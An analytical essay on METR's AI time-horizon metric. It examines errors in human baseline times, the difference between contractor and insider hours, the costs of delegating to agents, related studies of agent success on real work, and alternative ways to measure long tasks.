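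| 1 hour | 3.3 hours | 0.64 | 84 days |
| 8 hours | 18 hours | 0.94 | 122 days |
| 40 hours | 85 hours | 0.99 | 129 days |

The correction almost disappears once jobs take an insider a working day. So a fixed learning time is a poor reason to think that today's horizons are growing much faster than METR reports. It would mainly mean that the horizon measured in insider time grew extremely fast at first, then slowed to roughly the rate on METR's chart.

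The line can't apply to the whole chart. It implies that even an instant job takes a contractor 70 minutes, so a model with a horizon below 70 minutes would have no insider horizon. Yet o1, whose horizon is 39 minutes, scored above 0.8 on two of the five-minute issues.

Counting only successful attempts probably also creates a length-dependent error, by shortening the measured times of long tasks more than those of short ones. Suppose it doesn't affect 10-minute tasks but makes 32-hour tasks look like 16-hour ones. Then g is 0.87, and the 131-day doubling time should be 114 days. Kwa and colleagues accept that they may be underestimating the pace of improvement for this reason.

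### A comparison with SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of open-source issues, allows a rough test of the formula because its time labels assume an engineer partway between a contractor and an insider. The horizons Kwa and colleagues calculated from these labels doubled about every 70 days. On METR's own tasks, the horizons of models from 2024 doubled every 143 days.

They attribute this to labels that are far too short for the easiest issues, as the six issues they had contractors time suggested. Labels that are too short on easy tasks lower the horizons of weak models, which complete few harder tasks, but barely change the horizons of strong models. The trend line starts too low and so rises too steeply.

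Between the short and long issues in that sample, contractor time rose fourfold, from 32.9 minutes to 131.6, while the labeled time rose 31-fold, from 3.9 minutes to 120. These increases give a g of 0.40. Multiplying METR's 143 days by 0.40 gives a predicted doubling time of 58 days on SWE-bench Verified, fairly close to the 70 days that Kwa and colleagues found.

With times in minutes, the two contractor averages also give a = 19, so each model's SWE-bench horizon can be converted into contractor time.

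| Model | Horizon on METR's tasks | SWE-bench horizon, labeled time | SWE-bench horizon, converted to contractor time |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (November 2023) | 8.6 min | 1.2 min | 20 min |
| Claude 3 Opus | 6.4 min | 0.8 min | 18 min |
| GPT-4o | 9.2 min | 6.0 min | 39 min |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (original) | 18 min | 5.9 min | 39 min |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (newer) | 29 min | 17 min | 60 min |
| o1 | 39 min | 51 min | 93 min |

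From GPT-4 to o1, the horizon rose 4.6-fold on METR's tasks and 43-fold on SWE-bench's labels. After conversion, the SWE-bench horizon also rises 4.6-fold. The converted horizons are still two to three times as long as METR's (over four times for GPT-4o), but a roughly constant ratio has little effect on growth.

The match is this close partly by luck, because a and g depend on only six issues. If the four short issues had averaged 20 minutes instead of 33, g would be 0.55 and the converted rise would be about eightfold. Companies also had more reason to train their models for SWE-bench Verified, an industry standard, than for METR's mostly private tasks. This could have made the SWE-bench Verified trend steeper even if the human times had no errors.

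It isn't clear how much of the gap is due to context. A label of under 15 minutes might be correct for an engineer who knows the code, or the person who wrote the label might have been too optimistic. The doubling time is the same in both cases, but only the first would mean that AI was improving twice as fast when measured in the time of people who know the code.

### Recalculating the trend with uncertain times

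On 29 November 2026, ErnestScribbler published a reanalysis on the forum LessWrong that carries the uncertainty in human times through to the horizons and their doubling time. It accounts for failed attempts, tasks with only a few successful attempts, and tasks whose times METR estimated because nobody succeeded.

The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. For a doubling time of 131 days, that is a change of less than about 13 days, well within METR's existing confidence interval. The confidence intervals on the horizons widened by 14%, which is consistent with random errors mostly adding uncertainty.

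Errors had a larger effect on the horizons when they made all the human times too long or all of them too short. This could happen if, for example, METR's contractors were all unusually fast. ErnestScribbler found that if every time were wrong in the same direction by as much as people typically differ from one another, horizons would rise or fall by a factor of 2.3. That is 1.2 doublings, or a little over four months of growth at the recent rate.

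Counting failed attempts raised all the horizons by fairly similar amounts, from 28% to 47%. Even if the oldest model got the smallest increase and the newest the largest, the difference would add only a fifth of a doubling to the whole trend, so the doubling time barely changed.

METR may have given harder tasks to stronger baseliners, a possible bias that ErnestScribbler couldn't test. A 16-hour rating might then come from people who work twice as fast as those who did the 10-minute tasks. An average contractor would need 32 hours, and the true doubling time would again be 114 days instead of 131. The opposite bias is also possible if the best people were too busy for long jobs. ErnestScribbler asked METR for the data needed to check.

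Kwa and colleagues repeated their analysis using only baseliners whose ability they were confident in, then using each task's fastest time, and then its slowest. Their results were largely unchanged. But comparing the fastest and slowest people on a task can't reveal this bias, because if METR gave a hard task only to strong people, even the slowest of them would be fast.

### The flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes

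All the calculations so far assume that a task's true human time is a good guide to how hard it is for AI, which is hardly true on the flat stretch that Nguyen and Fithian found. Their model replaces the logarithm of human time with a curve f that can bend, and f is the same for every AI:

log-odds of success = α − β × f(log₂ t)

The log-odds are the logarithm of the ratio of the chance of success to the chance of failure, and α is the AI's overall ability. The horizon is the value of t at which the right-hand side is zero. A small gain in ability raises the horizon a lot where f is nearly flat, but only slightly where f is steep.

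Suppose difficulty rises only a fifth as fast as usual between 2 and 30 minutes of human time. A model could then cross that range, which spans 3.9 doublings, with less improvement than one doubling normally takes.

Nguyen and Fithian tested the bending curve by fitting it to some families of tasks and using it to predict success on the others. It predicted better than a straight line on all 12 of their measures. Most of the improvement came from models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. For some of those models, the new horizon fell outside METR's original 95% confidence interval.

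METR's trend still reflects the growth in models' ability, however. When Nguyen and Fithian plotted each model's ability α on a suitable scale, instead of converting it to a time, the points almost coincided with METR's published horizons, so the exponential rise would look much the same if the chart showed ability instead of hours. METR's straight-line fit averages over the flat stretch, which is why its horizons follow ability very closely, even where they are poor estimates of the task length at which a model succeeds half the time.

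Nguyen and Fithian don't explain why the stretch is flat. One conjecture is that the time people spend reading instructions flattens it, but if reading took the same time on every task, it would have the opposite effect. With 3 minutes of reading, a task with 1 minute of work would take 4 minutes and one with 12 minutes of work would take 15. The work would increase 12-fold but the recorded time less than fourfold, so difficulty should rise unusually fast with recorded time.

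Reading time could flatten the curve only if it varied between tasks. The share of time spent on instructions and submission did vary, from a quarter to three quarters on tasks of 5 to 15 minutes. A 5-minute task with a quarter of its time spent this way and a 15-minute task with three quarters both contain 3 minutes and 45 seconds of actual work. The two tasks might be equally hard for a model, although one's recorded time is three times the other's.

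This could explain part of the stretch, but probably not all of it. To account for all of it, a 30-minute task with the same amount of work would have to be nearly 90% instructions. METR's annotated recordings would allow a first check without timing anyone again.

### Does the slope matter more than the level?

METR's main defense against complaints about its human times is that the growth rate matters more than any one model's horizon. Kwa and colleagues illustrate this with o1, whose horizon was 39 minutes. A one-month horizon of 167 hours was about eight doublings away, or 4.8 years at one doubling every 218 days. The forecast would be delayed by 0.6 years if o1's true horizon were half as long, but by 4.8 years if the doubling time were twice as long.

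By the same reasoning, even a much larger error in level has a limited effect. Moss (2026) argues in *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* that METR's 80% horizons are off by an order of magnitude. At the four-month doubling time that Moss gives for METR's data, a tenfold error equals about 13 months of growth.

This defense was stronger in 2025 than it is now. If the best models have reached a horizon of one working week (40 hours), a one-month horizon is only about two doublings away, or a little over seven months at the recent rate. Halving the current horizon would delay the forecast by 3.6 months, and doubling the doubling time would delay it by seven. A twofold error in the growth rate used to matter eight times as much as a twofold error in level, and now it matters only twice as much. A fourfold error in level would now affect the forecast as much as a twofold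 error in the growth rate.

Kwa also argues in the January note that errors related to task length can't change the doubling time much, because METR's tasks span a roughly 10,000-fold range of lengths, or about 13 doublings. Even an error that grew steadily to fourfold across that range would amount to two doublings and change the doubling time by less than a fifth. This is a good argument about the trend since 2019.

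It is much weaker for recent growth, which covers far fewer doublings. Kwa passes on a caution from Tom Cunningham, a colleague at METR, that if METR has systematically overestimated or underestimated the length of its long tasks, which mostly lack baselines, it could have misjudged how much progress sped up in 2025.

The jump from o3's 2 hours to Opus 4.6's 12 hours shows how sensitive the recent rate is.

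| If the times behind Opus 4.6's horizon are | True horizon | Doubling time since o3 |
|---|---|---|
| Twice too long | 6 hours | 6.4 months |
| Correct | 12 hours | 3.9 months |
| Half what they should be | 24 hours | 2.8 months |

In the first row, most of the acceleration disappears and the doubling time is close to the original seven months. A twofold error is well within the range that METR found for researchers' estimates, although it would have to affect the long tasks as a group.

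Changes to the suite have already altered the estimated growth rate without anyone finding a large error. When METR enlarged the suite in January 2026, it also revised the human times of 26 existing tasks. The estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. GPT-5's estimated horizon rose by 55%, while those of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%. METR attributed the faster trend mainly to the new tasks' slightly different mix of difficulty. It regards the choice of tasks as a larger source of uncertainty than any choice in the analysis.

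A change in the trend would also be hard to interpret. Moss fitted four growth curves to METR's data and found that they matched it about equally well but gave very different forecasts. If the estimated lengths of long tasks were increasingly too high, the chart would bend upward, much as it would if progress were really speeding up.

Estimates matter even more in the November suite that Kinniment and colleagues used, because most of its human times are estimates. If all the suite's times were double their true values, the doubling time would still be correct for models measured only on that suite. But a trend line that joined those models to older ones with measured times would include one false doubling, equal to 3.6 months of progress at the recent rate. Nguyen and Fithian add that even accurate times might not help, since there is no reason to assume that difficulty keeps rising steadily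 with human time beyond the older suite's 30-hour limit.

Errors on very long tasks can also be larger than twofold. Epoch AI estimates that rebuilding the gotree program would take 2 to 17 weeks of human time, a range that spans about three doublings, or 11 months of progress at the recent rate.

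## What a time horizon says about work done by people who know the project

METR interprets the hours in its time horizons as the time a new hire or freelancer would need, and warns that an eight-hour horizon doesn't mean a model can do eight hours of an experienced professional's ordinary work. Still, as Witkin complains, people who share METR's chart often suggest that AI will soon replace a large share of knowledge workers.

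On this reading, a horizon is most useful to a company that would otherwise hire a freelancer for a self-contained programming job. It is a poor guide for a company that wants to replace the person who has maintained the program for six years. That person gets more done per hour than a freelancer and spends much of the week on work that METR's suite leaves out, such as talking to customers. Freelancers also pick up context if they stay, so the comparison fits their first job on a project better than later ones.

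### Converting a horizon into insider time

The hypothetical job used earlier to illustrate hand-off costs takes an insider 6 hours and a contractor 18. If a model does as well on real jobs as on test tasks that take a contractor the same time, a model with an 18-hour horizon would complete half of all jobs like this one. Its horizon measured in insider time would be 6 hours.

Converting a horizon into the time needed by someone who knows the project depends on how the contractor's disadvantage changes with the length of the job, so dividing every horizon by three would be a mistake. The table converts three horizons under four assumptions.

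| How long contractors take | 12-hour horizon | 18-hour horizon | 40-hour horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| As long as insiders | 12 hours | 18 hours | 40 hours |
| Three times as long on every job | 4 hours | 6 hours | 13 hours |
| 8 hours to learn the project, then 10 for every 6 of insider time | 2.4 hours | 6 hours | 19 hours |
| 70 minutes, then 2.1 times insider time (the line from METR's own issues) | 5 hours | 8 hours | 18 hours |

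The 12-hour column fits Claude Opus 4.6, and the 40-hour column fits the best models of late 2026. The uncertainty in a single horizon can matter as much as the choice of row. Cotra's interval for Opus 4.6 starts at 5.3 hours, and a contractor who needs 8 hours to learn a project would still be learning it at that point.

The first row is probably the closest for METR's own low-context tasks. The other rows describe real jobs, which METR didn't use to calculate the horizon. A company would need to know how much its own projects slow down a newcomer, which varies by project. A threefold difference in time also means much less between 2 and 30 minutes, where Nguyen and Fithian found a flat stretch, than at 30 hours.

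### Agents are not ordinary contractors

The conversion also assumes that whatever slows a contractor down makes the job correspondingly harder for an AI agent. In the invented job, the contractor spends 8 of the 18 hours learning the project. An agent can read the code in minutes, and its training already covers the common tools that METR's contractors had to ask about. If learning the project added no difficulty for the agent, the job would be only as hard as a 10-hour task. A model with an 18-hour horizon and a slope of 0.6 would succeed 62% of the time instead of 50%.

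But unless someone supplies them, an agent lacks the conversations, plans and unwritten priorities that colleagues share. A contractor who joins a video call may hear in passing that the client no longer wants the feature. Suppose a quarter of jobs depend on a fact like this that isn't in any file, and the agent fails all of those jobs. Its success rate would then fall from 62% to 47%, slightly below the rate it would have had if it were as slow to learn as a contractor.

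An agent's fast reading could therefore roughly offset its missing information, which may be why contractor time predicted the models' scores on METR's own issues. There is no reason to expect this balance to stay the same as models improve or companies give them more information.

### Albanie's context overhang

In a comment on the 2025 paper, the researcher Samuel Albanie predicted that horizons would soon rise well above METR's trend because of a "context overhang", meaning useful information that exists but that nobody yet gives to agents. Albanie starts from the roughly tenfold difference between maintainers and contractors on METR's software issues and treats it as the benefit of onboarding, the period in which new staff learn a project.

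Models take in text much faster than people, but agents don't get the background material that new staff get. Albanie lists chat threads, emails, future plans, meeting transcripts, and records of earlier work on the same server. Companies keep much of this material in forms that suit people, and giving an agent access to it creates security risks. Albanie expects the economic benefits to overcome both obstacles, and agents to gain at least most of what people gain from onboarding. If that happens, the trend would understate what agents can do, because many valuable long jobs need context and METR's tasks don't, provided that longer test tasks resembled real work.

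An agent might even learn a project better than any employee. Albanie imagines one that knows 10,000 emails and 100,000 chat threads. A person reading one a minute would need 11 months of full-time work to read them all. The most useful records would come first and later ones would add less, so Albanie predicted a sharp rise, then a smoother one.

The tenfold figure comes mostly from five-minute issues and is probably too high for long jobs. At the recent doubling time of 3.6 months, a tenfold gain would take a year, and a threefold gain would take less than six months.

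METR's existing tasks couldn't measure the gain either, because they come with everything needed to do them. A company's emails, for example, won't help anyone speed up a trading program. Albanie accepts that the prediction doesn't hold if the chart is only meant to forecast low-context tasks. A prediction market that Albanie set up on the next doubling time resolved to "yes" after METR tested o3. But o3 had done self-contained tasks without a company's records, so the result supports the forecast of faster growth but not the reason given for it.

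There is some evidence that agents can now use a company's internal knowledge. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) describes agents as excellent at troubleshooting the company's own research systems. Attendance fell at several teams' office hours for researchers with broken experiments, and one team stopped holding them. Posts to a main technical help channel also fell, and OpenAI knew of no other human-run channel that had taken over the questions.

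An outside contractor would know nothing about these systems, so this is progress on context. It is also the easiest kind of context to supply, because code, logs and error messages are already written down and a researcher can see whether the experiment now runs. Very little of the agents' output was high-level planning, even now. OpenAI didn't compare the same model with and without memory or company records, so better models may explain much of the change.

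### What a 50% success rate is worth to an insider

The delegation rule, b + r < pT, also applies to agents. The brief (b) and the review (r) must together take less time than the chance of success (p) times the insider's own time (T). For a task at a model's 50% horizon, that limit is half the insider's time. In the invented 6-hour job, the brief and review take exactly 3 hours, so a model with an 18-hour horizon would save the insider no time.

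Jobs shorter than the horizon have a higher p, but not all of them are worth handing over. The horizon is measured in contractor hours, while T is measured in insider hours. On METR's curve, again with a slope of 0.6, a model with a 40-hour horizon has a 95% chance of fixing the issue that took a contractor 81 minutes. The maintainer fixed it in 5 minutes and could easily spend that long explaining the issue and checking the model's fix.

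Some jobs also need much more than a 50% chance of success. In the January note on the limits of time horizons, METR's Thomas Kwa writes that certain tasks are worth automating only at a success rate of 98% or above, because the work must be reliable or its results are hard to check. On the same curve, a model with a 40-hour horizon at 50% success has a 27-minute horizon at 98%. The 27-minute figure is only illustrative, since METR's suite is far too small to measure success rates that high.

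When results are hard to check, the review will miss some failures. Adding their cost changes the rule to

b + r + (1 − p)mD < pT

where m is the share of failures that the review misses and D is the number of hours each one costs the insider, on top of redoing the job. Suppose an agent succeeds on 80% of 6-hour jobs, and the brief and review take 2 hours. Delegating saves 2.8 hours on average if the review catches everything. If it misses a quarter of the failures and each costs 40 hours, the saving falls to 48 minutes. At 80 hours each, the insider loses more than an hour per job.

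An agent can easily try again, but the insider has to review each new attempt. GPT-5, for example, never completed about a third of the tasks near its horizon and had mixed results on another third. If it completes the mixed ones half the time, then after failing a task once it has only a one-in-six chance of succeeding on the second try. For a 6-hour job, a second attempt is worth reviewing only if the review takes less than an hour.

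Kwa adds that doubling the horizon doesn't double the amount of work automated. A model that needs half as many interventions will probably fail in more complicated ways, so each intervention will take longer. To calculate how much time an agent saves, someone would have to record how long people spend writing prompts, waiting, checking and doing parts of the job by hand.

### Results on work that insiders assigned

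OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) estimates how often agents completed tasks from the company's own researchers without help. On tasks of two to four hours, the rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. On tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). Success rates differed more by kind of task than between these two lengths. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

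Applying METR's curve to the two October rates, with each band placed at its midpoint on a logarithmic scale, gives a rough 50% horizon of about 2.2 hours. The March rates give about 50 minutes, so this horizon doubled roughly every five months. The best models' horizon on METR's tasks is about 18 times longer.

Context can explain only part of the difference. OpenAI's September report describes the hours as estimates of how long "a human" would take, without specifying whether that person knows the company's code. If they are insider hours, 2.2 of them correspond to about 6 contractor hours on the line from METR's own issues, which still leaves a nearly sevenfold gap. OpenAI's standard was also strict, since a task that needed any help didn't count. In the September report, over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks involved at least one intervention. Vague requests and unclear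 goals probably account for some of the rest.

The choice of tasks also affects the result. Researchers presumably delegated the jobs they expected agents to do well, which makes the rates higher than they would be for all research work. The mix of tasks also changed between March and October, and The Rundown AI points out that better choices about what to delegate could explain some of the improvement. Anthropic has tried to cover all of its AI research and development, including work that nobody delegated, and estimated that Claude led 26% of the total in August, weighted by human working time. "Led" meant that Claude completed most of a task from a broad prompt under human supervision. Claude itself provided some of the ratings.

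Delegating a task can save time even when the success rate is below one half, if the brief is short. On a 3-hour task at 46%, the researcher saves time on average if the brief and review take less than 83 minutes. On a 6-hour task at 35%, the limit is 126 minutes, so the longer task leaves more time for the brief and review despite its lower success rate. In a survey of 101 people at OpenAI, the median respondent would hypothetically have given up 40% of their team's headcount for three months of access to frontier agents.

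The median researcher's use of the agents, however, cost $2,400 a day at list prices, about twice what the expert in Kwa and colleagues' cost estimate would earn in eight hours. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) puts the heaviest use at $23,000 a day.

### A study in which length hardly mattered

In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) tested AI on more than 6,000 tasks from the US Department of Labor's list of what people do in each occupation. GPT-5 turned the tasks into scenarios of about 150 words. Five models, drawn from a pool of 41 released between June 2023 and August 2025, answered each scenario in up to 700 words. People with at least six months' experience in the occupation then judged whether a manager would accept each answer without edits. They also reported how long the task takes a person, and the median was 2.75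 hours.

The judges thought a manager would accept 60% of the answers. A tenfold increase in task length lowered that share by only about 6.6 percentage points. When Mertens and colleagues fitted the same kind of curve to METR's data, the curve was four times as steep.

A time horizon means very little on a curve this flat, because a slightly stricter standard for success can shorten it greatly. The curve Mertens and colleagues fitted to all the models together crosses 50% at about 100 hours, or at 2.6 hours if the answer also has to be as good as an average worker's. They prefer to track the success rate itself, which rose by 8 to 10 percentage points a year.

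The set-up may have made the curve flatter. Every scenario had to contain all the information the model needed, so the hand-off was already complete. A worker who reports that a task takes a week probably means a week at their own workplace, including the time it takes to find out what the scenario already explains. It is also hard to see how 700 words could replace most week-long jobs. Mertens and colleagues calculate that the reported hours would have to be wrong by a factor of 5.5 at the median to explain the difference from METR's slope. They consider that implausible, but an error of that size seems quite possible for the longest tasks. A reported 40 hours would only have to include about 7 hours of the work that the model did, and people estimating a week's work from memory could easily be that far off.

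Computer and mathematical occupations had almost the same flat slope as the rest, so the subject of the work doesn't explain the difference. Mertens and colleagues think it matters more that METR's tasks tend to have definite right answers, while their own tasks were open-ended. The studies also count different people's hours.

| Source | Whose hours | Where the context comes from |
|---|---|---|
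| METR's test tasks | Contractors', timed or estimated | The instructions and files, with little else needed |
| Kwa and colleagues' software issues | Maintainers' and contractors', both timed | Maintainers already had it and contractors had to find it |
| OpenAI's research tasks | A person's, estimated | The researcher's request and whatever the agent can find |
| Mertens and colleagues' scenarios | Workers' in the occupation, from their own reports | The scenario |

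### Would a one-month horizon let AI learn a job?

Kwa and colleagues chose one month as their forecast target partly because new employees begin to finish onboarding and produce value around then. They argued that an AI with a one-month horizon could acquire context as an employee does, and so could also do high-context work. If they are right, the low-context reading of time horizons will soon matter much less, because the best models are about two doublings away from a one-month horizon.

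Long test tasks do involve some of the same learning. A model that rebuilds a 16,000-line program without seeing its code has to work out how a large, unfamiliar system behaves. A model that debugs a complex system has to keep track of what it has tried. Both skills would help it learn a company's codebase.

A month may not be long enough to cover onboarding, though. The source that Kwa and colleagues cite for onboarding times gives a range from a few weeks to more than a year. Suppose a job needs a month of learning and then 40 hours of work, or 207 hours in all. A model with a one-month horizon and a slope of 0.6 would succeed 45% of the time. If the learning takes a year, the success rate falls to 10%.

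The argument also depends on the agent having the same access as an employee. New employees can read old messages, sit in on meetings and ask colleagues questions. A self-contained task supplies all the necessary information at the start, so a model can do well on it without working out what is missing or whom to ask.

New employees also get feedback from a manager, whereas METR's tasks involve no interaction with a person. In the January note, Kwa asks whether an AI with a three-year horizon could replace someone on a three-year project with the usual feedback, or do the whole job independently, and concludes that the tasks can't answer this. Agents might do better with feedback than their horizons suggest. But a manager's comments are often vague and late, and Newsroom America notes that reinforcement learning is harder to apply where success is slow to confirm.

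Finally, employees remember what they learn. If an insider spends 40 hours answering a newcomer's questions and the newcomer stays for two years, that adds about 1% to the hours worked. If an agent forgets the answers after each job, the insider has to spend the 40 hours again every time, and would save time by doing any shorter job alone. An agent can avoid this by saving the answers in notes, which every later copy of it can read faster than a new employee could. A one-month horizon on self-contained tasks doesn't measure how well an agent keeps such notes or whether it notices when they are out of date.

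## Measuring long tasks without a contractor's unaided time

Few people will spend a month doing a job without AI so that METR can time them, and the best models are already close to finishing jobs of that length. Researchers can instead estimate the hours, build tasks from work that insiders have already done, measure the job in money, or compare two AI models on the same job.

### Experts' estimates

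The simplest substitute is to ask an expert to read a task and estimate how many hours a person would need. Nobody attempts the task, so nobody gives up, runs out of time or refuses to work without AI. The expert can also specify whose time they are estimating. For example, a maintainer could estimate their own time on a task they could never hand to a stranger, then guess how long a new hire would take.

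An expert's estimate of a task's length is only a little less accurate than one timed attempt. METR's error ranges are fourfold for an estimate and threefold for a timed attempt. If experts' errors were independent, the average of four estimates would be within twofold of the true length about 80% of the time, roughly as good as the average of two timed attempts. For a 40-hour task, an afternoon of reading would then replace two timed attempts, or about 80 hours of paid work.

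But experts who know a codebase all tend to forget what a newcomer has to learn, so the errors in their time estimates are unlikely to be independent. Asking more engineers would probably not have corrected the labels on the shortest SWE-bench Verified issues, which took contractors about eight times as long as labeled.

METR can only check estimates on tasks that someone has finished, and few of those take eight hours or more, so the error on longer tasks may be more than fourfold. Even with a fourfold error, the true length of a task rated at 40 hours could be anywhere from 10 to 160 hours. That range spans four doublings, or about 14 months of progress at the recent rate. Timing a few pieces of the task wouldn't establish its full length, because METR's long tasks by definition don't split into independent pieces.

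The November suite from Kinniment and colleagues relies mostly on estimates of how long tasks take people. If the estimators all tend to guess too high on long tasks, the suite's time horizons would be too long. METR would have to time people on some of those tasks to detect this bias.

### Estimates by language models

Language models are even cheaper estimators, and *WeirdML Time Horizons* bases a set of time horizons on their estimates. WeirdML is a benchmark of 17 unusual machine-learning tasks. In one, a program gets 1,000 sets of 512 points. Some points in each set trace a circle, square, triangle, pentagon or star, the rest are noise, and the program has to learn to identify the shape. The benchmark's creator couldn't afford to time people on the tasks, and instead asked GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 and Grok 4 how long a person would take.

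The prompt described that person as a median AI researcher who knows the standard software, has never seen the task, works alone without AI and can submit five attempts. It also included programs that AI models had written for the task, with their scores. The four models then estimated how long the researcher would need to reach scores of 25%, 50%, 70%, 90% and 95%.

The creator treated each of those scores as a separate pass mark and fitted the same kind of curve as METR. Horizons rose from 24 minutes for GPT-4 to about 38 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, doubling every 4.8 months (95% confidence interval 3.8 to 5.8 months). METR's doubling time since 2023, 131 days or 4.3 months, falls inside that interval. Its doubling time since 2024 is only 89 days. The WeirdML trend doesn't visibly bend at that point, but it has too few earlier models for this to mean much.

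The levels agree less well. METR gave Opus 4.6 a horizon of 12 hours, less than a third of the WeirdML figure. The four models that estimated the human times also disagreed with each other, sometimes by more than tenfold, and their estimates were probably too high overall. WeirdML's creator estimated the times for three of the tasks before looking at the models' answers. The creator's estimates were a third as long as the models' at the 25% mark and an eighth as long at the 95% mark. The creator reasoned that someone with weeks to spare can find shortcuts, such as labeling the data by hand.

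Scaling the models' estimates to match the creator's brings the horizons close to METR's, which the creator thinks is probably a coincidence. It also lengthens the doubling time to 5.7 months, because it reduces the estimates for the hardest tasks most. METR's doubling time of 4.3 months is then just below the confidence interval of 4.4 to 6.8 months. Nobody has timed a person on any of these tasks, so we can't tell whether the scaled or the original estimates are better.

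The estimates may also be partly circular. The prompt gave an example program for each band of scores that AI models had reached, and noted which bands had none. If no model had scored above 90% on a task, the estimator had evidence that the task was hard for AI, which might have raised its estimate of the human time. The "human" times would then partly measure difficulty for AI, and AI success would seem to follow human time more closely than it does.

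One of the creator's checks fits this suspicion. If human time measured difficulty perfectly, GPT-5 would have the same horizon at every pass mark, but its horizon was shorter at high marks than at low ones. The gap was smaller with the models' original estimates than with the scaled ones, which is what we would expect if the models had partly estimated how hard each task was for AI.

The creator's simpler explanation for the gap is that two results could take a person equally long to reach and still be very different for AI. Reaching 50% on one task may take a person a long time because it requires a lot of routine code, which AI writes quickly, while reaching 95% on another may depend on one clever idea.

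METR could test how well language models estimate human completion times by asking them about its private tasks that people have already completed. Accurate estimates would make the method more credible for jobs of a few hours, but not necessarily for jobs of three months.

### Tasks built from finished work

Engineers can also turn their own work into test tasks. Before starting a job, the engineer saves a copy of the code and writes a sentence or two about the goal. When the job is done, the engineer saves the result. An AI model then expands the short description into a full specification and drafts conditions for judging other solutions, and the engineer corrects both. An agent is then given the original code and the specification and attempts the same job.

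No contractor has to learn the project. If the engineer logs their hours, the task's length is a measured time from someone who already knows the project, which METR's suites almost never have. The engineer can also judge the result, so the task doesn't have to be one that software can score.

The review is quick because the reviewer has just done the job. They know which parts were difficult and what colleagues wanted, so they only have to decide whether they could have used the agent's work instead of their own. METR's maintainers had a similar advantage over contractors when they graded attempts at their own issues.

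If a review takes 5% of the hours the job took, a 40-hour job takes two hours to review. Twenty reviews, enough to test three models at METR's usual six runs each, would take as long as the job did. A single review of a 167-hour job would take more than a working day. Clear failures take less than 5% to review, and attempts that are almost good enough take more.

The engineer will review more slowly as they forget the details, which may happen before the next model comes out. A language model can apply the written conditions to any number of later attempts, but somebody first has to check that its verdicts match the engineer's.

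A brief written after the work is done is much more informative than one written before it. Suppose an engineer starts with a complaint that a nightly sales report is too slow. They spend 15 hours finding out that the report rereads every sale the company has ever made, and 25 hours changing it to read only new ones. If they then write a specification that asks for a report that reads only new sales, an agent given that specification can skip the first 15 hours of work. The logged time is still 40 hours, so the task looks 1.6 times as long as it is.

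Giving the agent the original complaint would put those 15 hours back into the task. But the conditions would then have to allow any good repair, including ones the engineer didn't think of. Testing agents on both versions would show how much of the job's difficulty came from working out what to do.

This method also favors successful work, because an engineer who abandons a job leaves no result to build a task from. Reviewers who judge a change the same day can't tell whether it will break in three months. Strategy documents and exploratory research are still hard to use, because even the person who did the work may struggle to describe a good alternative.

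### Combined human and AI cost

Researchers can measure a task by how much money it takes to complete instead of by unaided hours. The cost is everyone's pay for the time they spent on the task, plus the price of the AI they used. People can work as they normally would, so engineers who won't work without AI can still take part.

The invented job from the earlier hand-off example takes an insider 6 hours, or a contractor 18 hours plus 3 hours of the insider's time. Suppose the insider costs $150 an hour and the contractor $60, and that AI agents would cut the contractor's time to 6 hours.

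| | Insider alone | Contractor without AI | Contractor with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insider's pay | $900 | $450 | $450 |
| Contractor's pay | $0 | $1,080 | $360 |
| AI use | $0 | $0 | $100 |
| Total | $900 | $1,530 | $910 |

The cost includes the time of everyone who works on the job, including the insider's 3 hours, which a benchmark's clock leaves out. It also accounts for skill, to the extent that pay reflects it. The unaided contractor takes three times as many hours as the insider working alone, but the job costs only 1.7 times as much.

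The same job still has three prices, so researchers would need a rule for choosing one, such as using the price of the cheapest method anyone has tried. They would also have to accept that some long tasks rank below shorter ones. Rebuilding the gotree program would probably take an engineer weeks without AI, but it costs less than the 6-hour job, even with two hours of an insider's time added to the $251 AI bill.

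Falling AI prices cause a bigger problem, because a task's cost goes down while the task stays the same. If the price of AI fell by 90%, the contractor's AI bill would drop from $100 to $10 and the total from $910 to $820. But people would also use cheaper and better AI for more of the work. The contractor might then need only 2 hours and $50 of AI, for a total of $620. Correcting old costs for the new price of AI would therefore miss most of the change. The insider's $450 for the brief, questions and review would stay the same, but its share of the total would rise from about half to nearly three quarters.

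If researchers kept updating the costs, models could seem to get worse even as they improved. A model whose abilities stayed the same would complete half of all $910 tasks one year and half of all $620 tasks the next.

Researchers could avoid this by using dated baskets of tasks. They could price one basket in the second quarter of 2026 and another in the first quarter of 2027, and keep each basket's original prices permanently. They could then compare any two models on the same basket. To compare results from different baskets, they would have to price some tasks at both dates, much as statistical agencies link successive baskets of consumer goods. In the example, the price of the shared task fell by a factor of 1.5. A single conversion factor would be crude, because the price of a program like gotree might fall by a factor of ten while the price of a job consisting mostly of meetings hardly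 changed.

### Recording several attributes of each task

A measure based on time or cost alone works well only if that one number captures most of what makes a task hard. If human time did, a tidy two-hour task and a fuzzy two-hour task would be equally hard for a model, and it wouldn't matter which of them a benchmark included. Nguyen and Fithian model the difficulty θ of a task for AI as

θ = f(log₂ t) + family effect + remainder

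where f is the bending curve of human time described earlier, the family effect is common to similar tasks, and the remainder belongs to the one task. On METR's January suite they found human time a good guide overall, but that suite is short of fuzzy tasks, and the remainder could be larger across all the work people do.

To explain more of the remainder, researchers could record several attributes of each task, such as the cost of the labor, the calendar time a similar job usually takes, what someone would pay for the result, and how much information a person had to give an AI when they did the job together. They could then test which attributes predict AI success, and look at what the worst-predicted tasks have in common to decide what to record next.

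The amount of information a person has to supply is the attribute closest to context, and it can be measured in bits, as in information theory. Telling an agent which of eight equally likely designs the client wants supplies 3 bits, whether the answer takes one word or a page. In practice, somebody would have to estimate how likely each design seemed to the agent beforehand. The amount can also be measured only after a person and an AI have done the job together, and it would probably fall as models improved.

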